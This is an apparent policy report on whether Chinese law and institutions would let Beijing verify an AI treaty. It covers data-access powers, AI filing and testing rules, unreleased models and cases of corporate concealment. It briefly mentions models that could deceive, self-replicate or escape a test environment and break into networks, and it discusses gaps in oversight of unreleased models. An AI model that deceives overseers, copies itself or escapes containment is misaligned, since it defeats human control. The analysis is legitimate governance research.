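Article 35 of the Data Security Law requires the organisations and individuals concerned to cooperate when the police or state security agencies need to obtain data to protect national security or investigate crimes. The authorities must go through "strict approval procedures" under the relevant state rules and act lawfully. In the translation by Stanford University's DigiChina project, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), the article does not specify who gives approval, what evidence an officer needs or whether the company may see the paperwork.

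Other rules fill in some of these details. State security agencies both enforce administrative law and investigate crimes, and each role has its own procedural regulations, according to *Navigating China's National Security Compliance*, a guide for foreign companies by Zhong Lun, the law firm that wrote Huawei's legal opinion. The administrative regulations also set levels of approval, but officers do not need a judge's permission in either role.

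Under Article 48 of the Data Security Law, a company that refuses to hand over data receives an order to comply, a warning and a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, and responsible staff are fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The amounts match those in the Cybersecurity Law, but the authorities can impose the fine without waiting for a second refusal. The same article allows fines of up to 5 million yuan for giving data to foreign courts or police without approval.

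The National Intelligence Law lets agencies demand help without setting out any procedure. The approval requirement in the draft Data Security Law, which the legislature published in 2020, looked like a possible check on this power. DigiChina's *Five Important Takeaways From China's Draft Data Security Law* (2020) suggested that the draft "could mark a step toward limiting" the intelligence law's broad scope. The analysis warned that this would depend on what the procedures were, whether anyone oversaw them, whether companies could contest a demand, and how far written rules can restrain security agencies at all.

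The final law settled none of these points, but a lawyer could still argue for the narrower reading. The Standing Committee passed both laws, and when provisions passed by the same body conflict, China's Legislation Law generally gives priority to the newer and more specific one. On that reading, police and state security officers who want data must follow Article 35 and can demand it only to protect national security or investigate crime, so they could not demand a company's files for general economic intelligence.

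I find this argument reasonable in theory, but I doubt it would work in practice. Nothing in Article 35 makes it the only way to obtain data, so officers could describe the same demand as a request for help with intelligence work. The article also does not cover military intelligence. Neither law provides a court procedure for a company to make the argument before it hands over the data.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) would be the natural body to collect developers' declarations under an AI treaty, since it already receives filings about generative AI services, but it cannot use Article 35 of the Data Security Law to demand data. The police and the Ministry of State Security could use it to investigate a hidden training run if they treated the run as a threat to national security, and Chinese law defines national security loosely enough to allow this. Legislation implementing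 the treaty would have to give the CAC its own right to obtain training records or require the security agencies to pass them on.

### How officials get inside company systems

Police can get access most directly through inspections. Rules from 2018 let officers enter machine rooms, copy relevant material and test systems remotely for weaknesses. The Ministry of Public Security released measures to replace those rules on 7 August 2026, and they took effect on 1 October, according to *MPS Released Measures for Cyberspace Security Supervision and Inspection*, a notice from the American technology trade group USITO. The new measures apply to network operators, companies that handle data, and suppliers of network products and services. Police may inspect online, remotely or on site, and may carry out penetration tests, in which they try to break into a system as an attacker would. MLex's *China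 expands police cybersecurity inspections of data, algorithms under new rules* (2026) reports that the measures cover data processing and algorithms more explicitly than the earlier rules did.

An inspection could therefore bring officers into the room where a company trains its models, but they might not learn much about the training. An officer looking for weak passwords and unpatched software has no reason to work out how much computation a training run used, and may not know how. The new coverage of algorithms could change this, but after two months it is too early to tell.

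Shanghai's Party cyberspace office runs its own inspections. In a 2026 procurement notice, it sought a contractor to inspect about 30 organisations by 15 October. The contractor had to count the important websites, platforms and production systems and find out who was responsible for them, what data they stored, how well their owners protected them and how much harm an attack could do. It had to provide at least 15 local security engineers with three years' experience, keep the original inspection forms and scan reports, and not release the results without permission.

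Thirty organisations is not many for a city of about 25 million people, and the notice does not mention AI models or computation. But a treaty would need something similar, with qualified engineers who make an inventory and keep the original records so that others can check them later.

Other cities may be more or less thorough. Cory cites a 2025 article in the *Journal of Chinese Political Science* which found that municipal cyberspace offices vary even within one province, with some emphasising surveillance and others the local digital economy. An office that emphasises the local digital economy might be lenient with a successful local AI company.

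Companies that process the personal information of more than 10 million people must also audit their compliance every two years, under measures that took effect in May 2025. Cory notes that the CAC can require an outside audit of any company it thinks presents a material risk, a threshold the measures do not define. Since 20 August 2026, companies that handle important data, a legal category of data whose leak could harm national security or the public interest, have had to assess their data security every year. The news site Huanqiu reported that regulators may check how companies carry out these assessments. The audits and assessments produce records about a company's systems, but they concern how it protects data and would not normally show which AI models it had trained.

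**Decryption.** Inspectors who found the right hard drive might still be unable to read it if it was encrypted. Article 18 of the Counter-Terrorism Law (2015) requires telecoms operators and internet service providers to give the police and state security agencies "technical interfaces", decryption and other technical help to prevent and investigate terrorism. A technical interface is a connection through which officers can draw information from a system. This weakens Zhong Lun's claim, in its opinion for Huawei, that no Chinese law lets the authorities demand backdoors. Huawei could reply that the duty applies to companies that run telecoms networks, not those that make the equipment, but a cloud provider would struggle to make that argument.

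Article 84 of the Counterterrorism Law has the harshest penalties for refusing technical help. The ordinary fine is 200,000 to 500,000 yuan. In serious cases it is at least 500,000 yuan with no upper limit, and the police may detain responsible staff for up to 15 days. However, the duty to help applies only to terrorism. The police could invoke it if someone had planned an attack using a company's chatbot, but they would struggle to use it to decrypt the weights of a model that the company had failed to declare. For that, they would have to rely on Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law, which does not mention decryption.

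**Cybersecurity review.** Article 37 (formerly 35) of the Cybersecurity Law requires operators of critical infrastructure to undergo a national security review when they buy network products or services that might affect national security. Operators that use a product that has not passed face a fine of one to ten times the purchase price under Article 67 (formerly 65). The current review measures, from December 2021, also require a review of companies that hold data on more than a million users and want to list their shares abroad.

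The Cybersecurity Review Office, part of the CAC, can also start a review on its own initiative, though the measures require it to get approval from the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. It used the procedure against the ride-hailing company Didi in 2021 and the American memory-chip maker Micron in 2023. Cory points out that the office cited risks to critical infrastructure in the Micron case but never disclosed the facts behind them. He regards the whole system as a discretionary tool of state power more than a set of rules that companies can follow.

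Officials could learn from purchase reviews which chips a state telecoms carrier planned to install in a data centre before it switched them on. They would learn much less about a private developer that did not run critical infrastructure and had no plans to list abroad.

Article 24 of the Data Security Law subjects any data handling that may affect national security to a separate review. The law does not name the agency in charge. The review decision is final, so a company cannot sue over it as it can over an ordinary fine.

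**Incident reporting.** Article 27 (old 25) of the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to report security incidents to the authorities without waiting for a demand. Measures in force since 1 November 2025 combine older reporting duties into a single system. For more serious incidents, operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report and most other network operators have four. A company that fails to report risks fines under Article 61 of the law.

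This could help Beijing use its new incident channel with Washington. If a Chinese model got out of its test environment and broke into another company's network, the developer would probably have to tell regulators within hours of noticing. But if the developer discovered during training that a model had dangerous abilities, and no network had been harmed, there might be no cybersecurity incident to report.

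### The powers compared

The fines in this table are in yuan. None of these powers requires a court order.

| Power | Agency | Trigger | Approval needed | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical support (Cybersecurity Law, Art. 30) | Police, state security | Protecting national security or investigating crime | None specified in the article | 50,000–500,000 if the company still refuses after an order or the case is serious; staff 10,000–100,000 |
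| Inspections (Cybersecurity Law, Art. 51; police measures of 2026) | CAC, police, other regulators | Supervision of network and data security | None specified in Art. 51 | Same as for technical support |
| Obtaining data (Data Security Law, Art. 35) | Police, state security | Protecting national security or investigating crime | "Strict approval procedures" within the state | 50,000–500,000; staff 10,000–100,000 |
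| Decryption and technical interfaces (Counter-Terrorism Law, Art. 18) | Police, state security | Preventing or investigating terrorism | None specified in the article | 200,000–500,000, with no upper limit in serious cases; staff fines and up to 15 days' detention |
| Cybersecurity review (Cybersecurity Law, Art. 37; review measures of 2021) | Cybersecurity Review Office | Critical infrastructure purchases, some foreign listings, or the office's own initiative | Party commission, if the office starts the review itself | 1–10 times the purchase price for using products that have not passed; staff 10,000–100,000 |
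| Incident reporting (Cybersecurity Law, Art. 27; measures of 2025) | CAC, police, other regulators | A cybersecurity incident | None, because the duty is automatic | Up to 10 million in the worst cases; staff up to 1 million |

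## What do Chinese regulators already see inside AI developers?

Before a company offers a chatbot to the Chinese public, it must describe its training data to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), test the model, and let officials test it too. The CAC therefore knows a good deal about how Chinese chatbots answer questions. It has a much weaker right to the information an AI treaty would cover, such as how many chips a developer uses or what its unreleased models can do.

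### Registration and filing

China has no general AI law. *AI laws and regulation in China*, an overview by the international law firm CMS, lists separate rules on recommendation algorithms, "deep synthesis" (software that creates or alters text, images, audio and video) and generative AI. Technical standards give the detailed requirements.

The recommendation rules created an algorithm registry in March 2022. A company must register within ten working days of launching a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. It must report the type of algorithm and what the service does, and submit its own risk assessment. The deep synthesis rules extended this duty in January 2023, including to companies that supply the technology to others.

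Article 17 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, also from 2023, added a security assessment for generative AI services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Officials read that phrase broadly, to include ordinary public chatbots. In practice, the company applies to its provincial cyberspace office before launch. It submits its safety assessment, rules for labelling training data, blocked keywords and the questions it used to test the model. The provincial office reviews these documents and passes them to the CAC in Beijing for a decision.

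By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed this filing, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) ("Notice on filed generative AI services, September to October 2026"). The total at the end of June was 988, according to TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) ("988 generative AI services filed by 30 June"). By the end of October, another 955 apps and features had registered with local offices, a procedure for products that call a filed model directly. Apps must display the name and number of the model they use, so officials can trace each app to its model.

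A treaty would involve far fewer developers than these figures suggest, because the CAC counts services, and many come from companies that adapted someone else's model. *China's AI Policies*, a draft report by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, counted 15 Chinese organisations that had published an original model with at least 250 billion parameters (weights) since the start of 2025, compared with four in the United States. The number of parameters is only a rough guide to how much computation the training took, and the count leaves out models whose weights are private. Even so, a treaty on the largest training runs would probably concern a few dozen Chinese developers at most, and the CAC presumably has a filing from each one that offers a public chatbot in China.

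### Who tests the models, and for what?

The company first tests the model itself or pays someone else to do it. The main national standard is GB/T 45654-2025, which CMS describes as covering training data, model security and other security measures. It grew out of a technical document from February 2024, TC260-003, which set out the tests in numbers:

- Companies had to reject a source of training data if more than 5% of its content was illegal or harmful.
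- They needed at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. When staff checked the answers to a random sample of 1,000, at least 90% had to be acceptable.
- The model had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample of harmless ones.

The 31 risks included subversion, terrorism, discrimination, intellectual property infringement and unreliable medical answers. TC260-003 also told companies to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help someone make biological or chemical weapons, but set no test for these abilities.

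Officials then run their own tests. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that cyberspace officials around the country were putting batches of questions to models from ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies, many of them about politically sensitive topics and Xi Jinping. The officials also reviewed training data and safety procedures.

Some Chinese researchers test for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published an evaluation of leading models that covered biological and chemical risks, cyberattacks and self-replication. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which the CAC posted that September, also discusses weapons and loss of human control. But the framework is guidance, so it does not require developers to run such tests or send the CAC the results.

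### What companies must explain to inspectors

Article 19 of the Interim Measures lets the relevant authorities inspect generative AI services. On request, the provider must explain the source, size and types of its training data, how staff labelled the data, and how the algorithm works. It must also give the inspectors the technical help and data they need. The duty to explain is valuable because an official who copied a developer's files might not understand them without an explanation.

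Officials could use the answers to estimate how much computation a training run took. A common approximation for language models is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of parameters the model uses to process each token (a word or part of a word), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. DeepSeek published these figures for its V3 model in December 2024: 37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which an inspector could compare with a treaty's limit. The estimate leaves out failed runs and smaller experiments. It also leaves out most reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns from its own attempts at tasks and which can use a great deal of computation.

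If a provider refuses to cooperate, the authorities can ultimately suspend its service under Article 21, unless another law already sets the penalty. A suspension would hurt a company that depends on its chatbot far more than the Cybersecurity Law's fines for refusing technical help. It would do little to threaten a company that had not released the model in question.

Article 19 also requires officials to keep confidential any trade secrets they learn, so the CAC would need clear legal authority before passing a developer's answers to a foreign inspectorate.

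AI is already part of the CAC's ordinary inspections. MLex's *AI, data protection take center stage in sweeping Chinese regulatory inspections* (2025) reports that AI features prominently in the agency's checklist for inspecting companies. The CAC issued the checklist after the State Council's General Office called for strict regulation of such inspections. If a treaty required inspectors to count chips, the CAC would probably have to add that to the checklist.

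### How this compares with what a treaty would need

| What a treaty would need to know | What the AI rules provide | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | An assessment of whether chip supplies are secure, under TC260-003 | Any count or address |
| Size of training runs | The amount of training data and an explanation of the algorithm, if inspectors ask | The computation used, and runs that did not lead to a public service |
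| Dangerous capabilities | Tests of harmful content and refusals | Required tests of help with weapons, hacking or escape from human control |
| Custody of weights | General security duties | A record of every copy and who can use it |
| Internal use of unreleased models | Ethics review of some research | Any routine report of what the models are or what they do |

Article 2 of the Interim Measures leaves a gap for unreleased models. The measures apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, and Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. A developer could train a model far more capable than its public chatbot and use it internally for a year, perhaps to write code or design the next model, without filing anything under the measures. A model offered only to customers abroad would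 also be exempt. This gap is serious for a treaty because a developer's most capable model is often unreleased.

Ethics rules can apply before release. According to CMS, trial measures on AI ethics cover research and development that may put health, human dignity or public order at risk. They specifically list models that could mobilise the public and highly autonomous decision-making systems meant for dangerous settings. China's general research ethics rules from 2023 contain a nearly identical list and require outside experts to check a company's own ethics review of such projects. A large language model might well qualify. The reviewers would learn of the project and its purpose, but would have no particular reason to record the computation it used.

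Other parts of the state probably know more about chips than the CAC does. The industry ministry licenses data centres, and planning officials review the energy use of large projects. A spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said China's AI computing capacity at the end of June was 2.8 times its level a year earlier, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業* ("State planner to speed up AI law"). He also said the state needed to coordinate where companies build the national computing network, which could attract 4 trillion yuan (about $560 billion) in new direct investment between 2026 and 2030.

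The NDRC must have some information from operators to produce that growth figure, but a national total does not show which company used which chips. It would be hard to work this out from one set of records. Jernite and colleagues note that Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei, Tencent and Baidu all have meaningful shares of the AI cloud market, and state telecoms carriers also run data centres. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented but may not know what the customer trained on them. The customer knows about the training but may not know exactly where the chips are, so a treaty declaration would have to combine information from both.

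In May 2025, the industry ministry issued a plan that calls for standard identifiers for computing resources and aims to connect public computing facilities across the country by 2028. The plan is meant to help customers find spare capacity, but the identifiers could also help officials build a register of chips. Clusters that developers build for their own use might not be included.

The Data Security Law requires a company to protect its model weights, but the AI rules do not require it to list the copies. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, so it no longer matters who holds copies of those models. It would matter for a model that the developer had not yet released or had kept private because it was dangerous.

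### The planned AI law

Article 20, the Cybersecurity Law's new article on AI, puts no duty on companies. CMS describes it as setting a direction for legislation, which is closer to the text than the stronger claims officials and scholars have made. Xinhua wrote in July 2026 that the amended law had brought AI into China's cybersecurity legislation. Zhi Zhenfeng, the legal scholar who commented on the law's new fines, said it provided a solid legal basis for making AI trustworthy and controllable.

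A comprehensive AI law could require developers to report their training runs, but China has been slow to pass one. The State Council said in 2023 that it was preparing a draft for the legislature. In May 2026 it promised to speed up work on a comprehensive law, along with legislation on data, computing power and algorithms, according to Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) ("Giving priority to encouraging innovation and supporting development"). The legislature was less definite in its own plan for the year, telling the relevant bodies to research and draft AI legislation, which it would consider if circumstances allowed.

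On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, repeated the promise of faster work. Caixin reports that he also called for safety standards and ethical rules covering the whole life cycle of AI. If lawmakers take "whole life cycle" literally, the rules would apply to a model during training, before the public could use it.

Zhi told Legal Daily that China should eventually move algorithm filing and security assessment from ministry rules into higher-ranking law. This would also make a treaty easier to implement, though that is not why Zhi wants the change. He thinks AI legislation should prioritize encouraging innovation.

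### Frontier models as security assets

In mid-2026 Chinese officials began to discuss unreleased models directly with the companies developing them. The Ministry of Commerce led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report from 8 July based on three unnamed sources. Officials from the National Development and Reform Commission attended too. One source said officials had discussed making the leak or theft of proprietary AI technology a national security offence and restricting who could fund AI start-ups. Officials had not settled the scope of the restrictions, and it was unclear whether any would take effect.

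Officials could not enforce a limit on unreleased models without knowing which ones existed and how capable they were. At a roundtable in May, Chinese legal experts proposed a system that might give officials this information. Basic open-source AI tools would need only a simple filing, while more advanced technology would go through a security review. The most sensitive frontier models would be restricted to domestic use or barred from public release. Sorting models into these categories would mean testing their capabilities before release, which the current rules do not require. The test results could also give Beijing much of the information it would need to declare under a treaty.

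China wants this information to protect its technology and defend itself against foreign models. Two of the Reuters sources said the authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, against Chinese interests. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, cited Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that AI was making cyberattacks much easier in a September article for the CAC's magazine, according to a summary on the financial site JRJ.

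Chen's article lists six kinds of risk: political subversion, cyberattacks, espionage and data leaks, foreign technology monopolies, social disruption, and changes in warfare. It does not list loss of human control over AI, although Xi had spoken in July of the need to maintain that control. Chen also calls AI a strategic industry and says that security should be the baseline requirement for developing it (translated by Cowhig (2026) in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*).

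Chen called for a system to control AI risks, with stronger security reviews, closer coordination between departments and a platform to monitor risks and give early warnings, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). He also wanted specific laws on AI research, development and use. Such laws could require companies to report unreleased models, and a platform connected to their data centres could show officials training runs in progress. China Daily does not report what data the platform would collect or which agency would run it. If the Ministry of State Security had a large role, it might be reluctant to share the results with foreign inspectors, since Chen's article also warns that foreign intelligence agencies are using AI to collect China's key data and trade secrets.

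## Can Chinese companies refuse the state, or hide things from it?

Large Chinese technology companies have sometimes resisted official demands, in one case for years, but in the best-documented cases they eventually gave way. Hiding things from the state has been easier. The ride-hailing company Didi broke data laws for seven years before regulators punished it, and local officials have sometimes helped companies mislead the central government. An AI treaty would depend on Beijing knowing what its developers were training, so concealment is probably a bigger threat to the treaty than open refusal.

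### Companies that resisted

The longest documented resistance was over loan records. In March 2018 the People's Bank of China, the central bank, launched a credit-scoring company called Baihang to cover 460 million people with no formal credit history. An industry association overseen by financial regulators held 36% of it, and eight private companies, including affiliates of Alibaba and Tencent, held the rest (Shen, *New Credit Bureau Finds Good Data Is Hard to Come By*, 2019). The central bank had made the companies shareholders because it expected them to hand over customer data smoothly (TechNode, *Tencent, Alibaba refuse to disclose user data to state-backed credit company*, 2019).

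The Financial Times reported in September 2019, citing two people familiar with the project, that Alibaba and Tencent had withheld their loan data from Baihang anyway. After a year and a half, Baihang's coverage was still incomplete. A Baihang executive responded that the company was discussing data sharing, according to China Banking News, but stopped short of denying the report.

The central bank gained leverage in November 2020, when regulators stopped Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, from selling $37 billion of shares. Ant still shared only a fraction of its data and argued that privacy law required each user's consent, according to Finextra's *Ant tussles with Beijing on sharing customer data*. In September 2021 Ant's consumer credit service, Huabei, began sending records to the central bank's credit database and refused to serve anyone who did not consent. Asia Business Daily's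 *Ant Group Raises White Flag* reports that the records covered the date each account opened, its credit limit and its repayments, but not what customers had bought.

Ant also accepted a state-backed investment group as a partner in a new credit bureau, Qiantang, and each took 35%, according to Euronews (2021). The central bank separately ordered more than a dozen companies, including Tencent and Meituan, to share data such as shopping records and travel history with state-backed bureaus. Some of the companies resisted that order too, according to Central Banking's *PBoC pushes big techs to hand over user data, report says*.

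The central bank therefore got part of what it wanted from Ant after about three and a half years. An AI developer would find it harder to hold out for that long. Training logs contain little personal information, so the developer could not refuse on the grounds that its users had not consented, although it could argue that the logs were trade secrets. The demand would also probably come from a regulator or the police, rather than from a company like Baihang.

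Didi defied regulators more openly and faced consequences sooner. It listed its shares in New York on 30 June 2021, reportedly after regulators had warned it to wait. Two days later the Cybersecurity Review Office opened a review, according to DigiChina's *CAC Announces ‘Cybersecurity Review’ of Ride-Hailing Giant Didi, Just After Its IPO* (2021). Officials ordered app stores to remove Didi's apps and stopped it from registering new users. In May 2022 Didi announced that it would leave the New York exchange.

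On 21 July 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and its two top executives 1 million yuan each. The company's fine was more than 4% of its annual revenue, close to the 5% maximum under the Personal Information Protection Law, according to Morgan Lewis' *Cyberspace Administration of China Issues Statement on Didi’s $1.2B Fines* (2022). Didi said it "sincerely accepts" the decision.

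The CAC listed 16 violations, almost all of them about collecting or analysing too much personal information. It also accused Didi of "feigning compliance" and "maliciously evading supervision", but withheld the details on national security grounds (translated in Webster, *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe ‘Despicable’ Data Abuses*, 2022). In DigiChina's *Unpacking the DiDi Decision* (2022), Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group asked whether Didi had hidden data from inspectors or only ignored their advice about the share listing. The CAC has not answered that question.

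Another contributor to that forum, Mingli Shi, pointed out that the CAC began with a cybersecurity case and ended with a fine based mainly on privacy law, which allows much larger penalties. A company that refuses an inspection can therefore risk more than the modest fines for refusal under the Cybersecurity Law. Large companies have usually committed some other violation that carries a heavier fine, and regulators who want to punish defiance can look for it.

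**Alibaba Cloud and Log4j.** In another case, the government punished Alibaba Cloud for being slow to report a software flaw to it. On 24 November 2021, one of the company's engineers emailed the Apache Software Foundation, an American non-profit, about a severe flaw in Log4j, a free tool that thousands of programs use to record their activity. Security researchers normally tell the people who maintain the software first. China's industry ministry heard about the flaw from a third party on 9 December, according to ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*. Alibaba told the ministry on 13 December, according to a Chinese embassy official quoted in the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), a US government inquiry.

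South China Morning Post's *Apache Log4j bug* cites a Chinese newspaper report that the ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing information about cyber threats. The Post, which Alibaba owns, says the new rules encourage companies to notify the government first, so it is not clear that Alibaba broke a binding rule. The ministry published no statement, and the Chinese government did not answer when the American inquiry asked whether it had sanctioned the company.

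Alibaba Cloud was a formal partner of the ministry, but it still took 19 days to report one of the most serious software flaws ever found. The most likely explanation is that an engineer followed usual professional practice and nobody thought of telling the ministry. Developers might be just as slow to report an AI incident or a training run unless their engineers knew about the duty to report and had practised doing it.

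On 3 December 2025, staff of the online retailer Pinduoduo fought with market regulators who had come to investigate at its Shanghai headquarters. Its parent, PDD Holdings, dismissed several people from its government relations department after the fight, according to Caixin Global's *PDD Fires Government Relations Staff After Fistfight With Regulators* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *China Deepens PDD Probe After Fistfights With Regulators* (2026) reported that the authorities sent more than 100 investigators from several agencies to the headquarters over the following weeks.

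In January 2026 the Shanghai tax authorities fined PDD 100,000 yuan for filing tax information late. In April the national market regulator imposed penalties of 1.52 billion yuan (about $210 million) on it, according to DoNews, a Chinese technology news site. This was the largest share of the 3.6 billion yuan imposed on seven platforms that had failed to check food sellers' licences. It is unclear whether the fight increased the amount. By July, PDD was buying an office and adding 5,000 jobs in Xiongan, a new city near Beijing that Xi Jinping has championed, according to *Temu owner PDD embraces China's 'city of the future' after regulatory debacle* (Chen, 2026). That looks like an attempt to repair relations, though the company may also have had commercial reasons.

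Pinduoduo's missing records may be more relevant to a treaty than the fight. In September 2026, a Shanghai district regulator fined the company 540,000 yuan (about $76,000) over 190 illegal advertisements. For false advertising, the law sets the fine at three to five times the advertising fee, or between 200,000 and 1 million yuan if the fee cannot be calculated. The regulator had to use the fixed range because Pinduoduo had kept no separate accounts of what merchants paid to promote their products, according to Ding (2026), in *因190条违法广告，拼多多又“栽跟头”* ("Pinduoduo stumbles again over 190 illegal advertisements"). In June, Beijing's market regulator had also found that the company could not document the size of a subsidy campaign it advertised as worth 10 billion yuan, Global Times' *Major e-commerce platforms in China summoned by market regulator* (2026) reported.

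Pinduoduo may have paid less because it had no records, but nobody can tell without knowing the fees. A treaty's implementing legislation could create the same problem if the penalty for an undeclared training run grew with the computation used, while the penalty for missing logs was small and fixed. A developer that had broken the rules would then be better off keeping no logs.

### Pressure outside the law

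Chinese officials can also influence a company without making a legal demand. The Communist Party's constitution calls for a Party organisation wherever there are at least three Party members, and China's Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for the organisation's activities. Almost every large technology company has a Party committee. In state-owned companies, these committees discuss major decisions before the board does. In private companies, their formal role is weaker, and the Party secretary is often a senior employee whose career depends on the firm.

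A company's Party committee could pass instructions to employees who are Party members, and those members could tell the Party about a hidden training run. How often either happens is not publicly known. A committee secretary who is also a company executive might put the company first, particularly if its success pleased local Party leaders.

Some state investors hold special management shares, often called golden shares. These are small stakes, typically 1%, with unusual rights, such as a seat on the board or a veto over certain decisions. The Party proposed them in 2013 for state-owned media companies that were being restructured, and state funds later bought similar stakes in private internet companies. A fund controlled by the CAC has taken stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent, according to *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025).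 In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors.

Ordinary state shareholdings in AI companies are fairly small. Cheng and Lim examined 15 companies that the science ministry named as "AI national champions" between 2017 and 2019, and found that state investors owned an average of 6.17%. Ten of the 15 had no state equity, and the surveillance camera maker Hikvision, at 41.6%, accounted for almost half of the total. The list is old, and includes an education company but not DeepSeek or ByteDance.

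Even a minority stake can give the state a say in a company's strategy. The state-owned carrier China Mobile bought a stake in iFlytek, which makes speech recognition software, and their agreement created a board strategy committee with a seat for China Mobile's nominee. Cheng and Lim argue that such arrangements make companies more attentive to official priorities without the state having to give orders. But they do not measure this effect, and companies with no state shareholders may be just as attentive.

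A board seat is of limited use for verification. A director sees budgets and strategy papers, which might show that a company was spending billions of yuan on chips, but would not normally show how much computation a particular training run had used. The director may also sit on the wrong board, because the state usually buys golden shares in the subsidiary that holds licences for news or video, and a different subsidiary may train the models.

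Pressure on individuals probably does more than the Cybersecurity Law's fines to deter AI founders from refusing Beijing's demands. Chinese authorities stopped executives of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while they investigated its sale to Meta, and later blocked the deal. Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, largely disappeared from public view after he criticised financial regulators in 2020. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, argues that such cases have taught founders to defer to the state.

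Companies also influence the state. Cheng and Lim note that Pony Ma of Tencent submitted more than 50 proposals as a member of the national legislature, and that Robin Li of Baidu used a seat on the state's main advisory body to lobby for rules that favoured self-driving cars. Founders with such access may be able to persuade officials to soften a demand before issuing it, and the public would never hear of a dispute.

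### Requests that leave no record

All of these cases involved economic or technology regulators. There is almost no public record of how companies respond when the Ministry of State Security or the police secretly ask for data, partly because those who help must keep quiet about it. Cory told the US-China commission that no major Chinese platform operating in Southeast Asia publishes a report on the government demands it receives, whereas large American companies do.

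Because there is no public record of secret requests, the known cases are a biased sample, drawn from relatively open agencies and from disputes that went badly enough to reach the press. Companies might comply with every secret request within hours, or they might quietly bargain over many. Quick compliance seems more likely, given the penalties and the lack of a court to appeal to, but the Ant and Didi cases cannot prove it.

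### When local officials help to hide things

Even if a company never refuses, the central government may not learn the truth, because it relies on local officials with their own interests. It sets targets and writes rules, but provinces and cities do most of the enforcement, and the Party promotes their leaders partly based on local economic growth.

Air pollution is the best-studied example. In 2013 Beijing ordered steep cuts in smog, and Hebei and Shandong, two heavily industrial provinces, needed some of the largest. Their local governments protected factories by under-reporting emissions, disabling air quality monitors and delaying enforcement. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed local officials and reported to the central authorities. The inspections began with a pilot in Hebei around the start of 2016. In 2016 the environment ministry also took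 over running more than 1,400 urban monitoring stations from local governments.

Good statistical evidence indicates that the local figures had been wrong. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, studied Chinese cities that switched to automatic monitors that sent readings straight to Beijing. After the switch, reported levels of PM10, a common measure of airborne particles, immediately rose by about 35% and stayed higher. The air had not suddenly become dirtier, so the earlier reports had presumably been too low.

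City officials could have similar reasons to protect an AI developer. Shenzhen has set aside up to 500 million yuan (about $70 million) a year to support AI model development and training, according to Cheng and Lim, and other cities compete with tax breaks, land and cheap electricity. Officials who helped pay for a training run would be reluctant to report that it broke a treaty. The CAC's local offices already vary in how far they favour local business, and a lenient one could pass an incomplete generative AI filing on to Beijing without questioning it.

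Local governments have let favoured companies move ahead of national rules. Wuhan allowed Baidu to run fully driverless taxis in 2022, before China had a national law on liability for accidents, and Baidu had more than 400 there by 2024. Meituan began delivering meals by drone in Shenzhen in 2021 but got formal approval from the national aviation regulator only in 2023. Cheng and Lim also cite a study which found that, between 2007 and 2018, Chinese companies spent more on entertainment and donations when a new local leader took office.

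These examples show leniency rather than concealment. Everyone in Wuhan could see the taxis, and Beijing could have stopped them at any time. A training run inside a data centre is much less visible, so a lenient local official could do more harm by failing to look.

Companies can also exploit these regional differences. In March 2023 Google suspended Pinduoduo's shopping app after finding malicious code in versions distributed outside Google's store, and the security company Kaspersky confirmed that some versions exploited flaws in Android to take control of users' phones. CNN reported in April that about 100 people at Pinduoduo had worked on finding and using such flaws since 2020. A current employee told CNN that they first targeted users in rural areas and small towns and avoided Beijing and Shanghai, to reduce the risk of exposure. The industry ministry regularly named apps that broke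 privacy rules, but it had not caught Pinduoduo's.

Private security researchers exposed malicious code in Pinduoduo's app because they could download the app and take it apart. Outsiders cannot do this with an unreleased AI model. But a large training run needs far more visible resources than malicious code does, including a building, a power supply and thousands of chips.

### Can Beijing count its own chips?

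China publishes national totals for computing capacity, but the central government seems not to have always known how much of that capacity was in use. Local governments and investors rushed to build AI data centres after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. By March 2025, as much as 80% of the new capacity was idle, according to Chinese media reports cited by MIT Technology Review. In July 2025, Reuters reported that many data centres were running at only 20 to 30% of capacity and that the state planning agency had begun a nationwide assessment of the sector.

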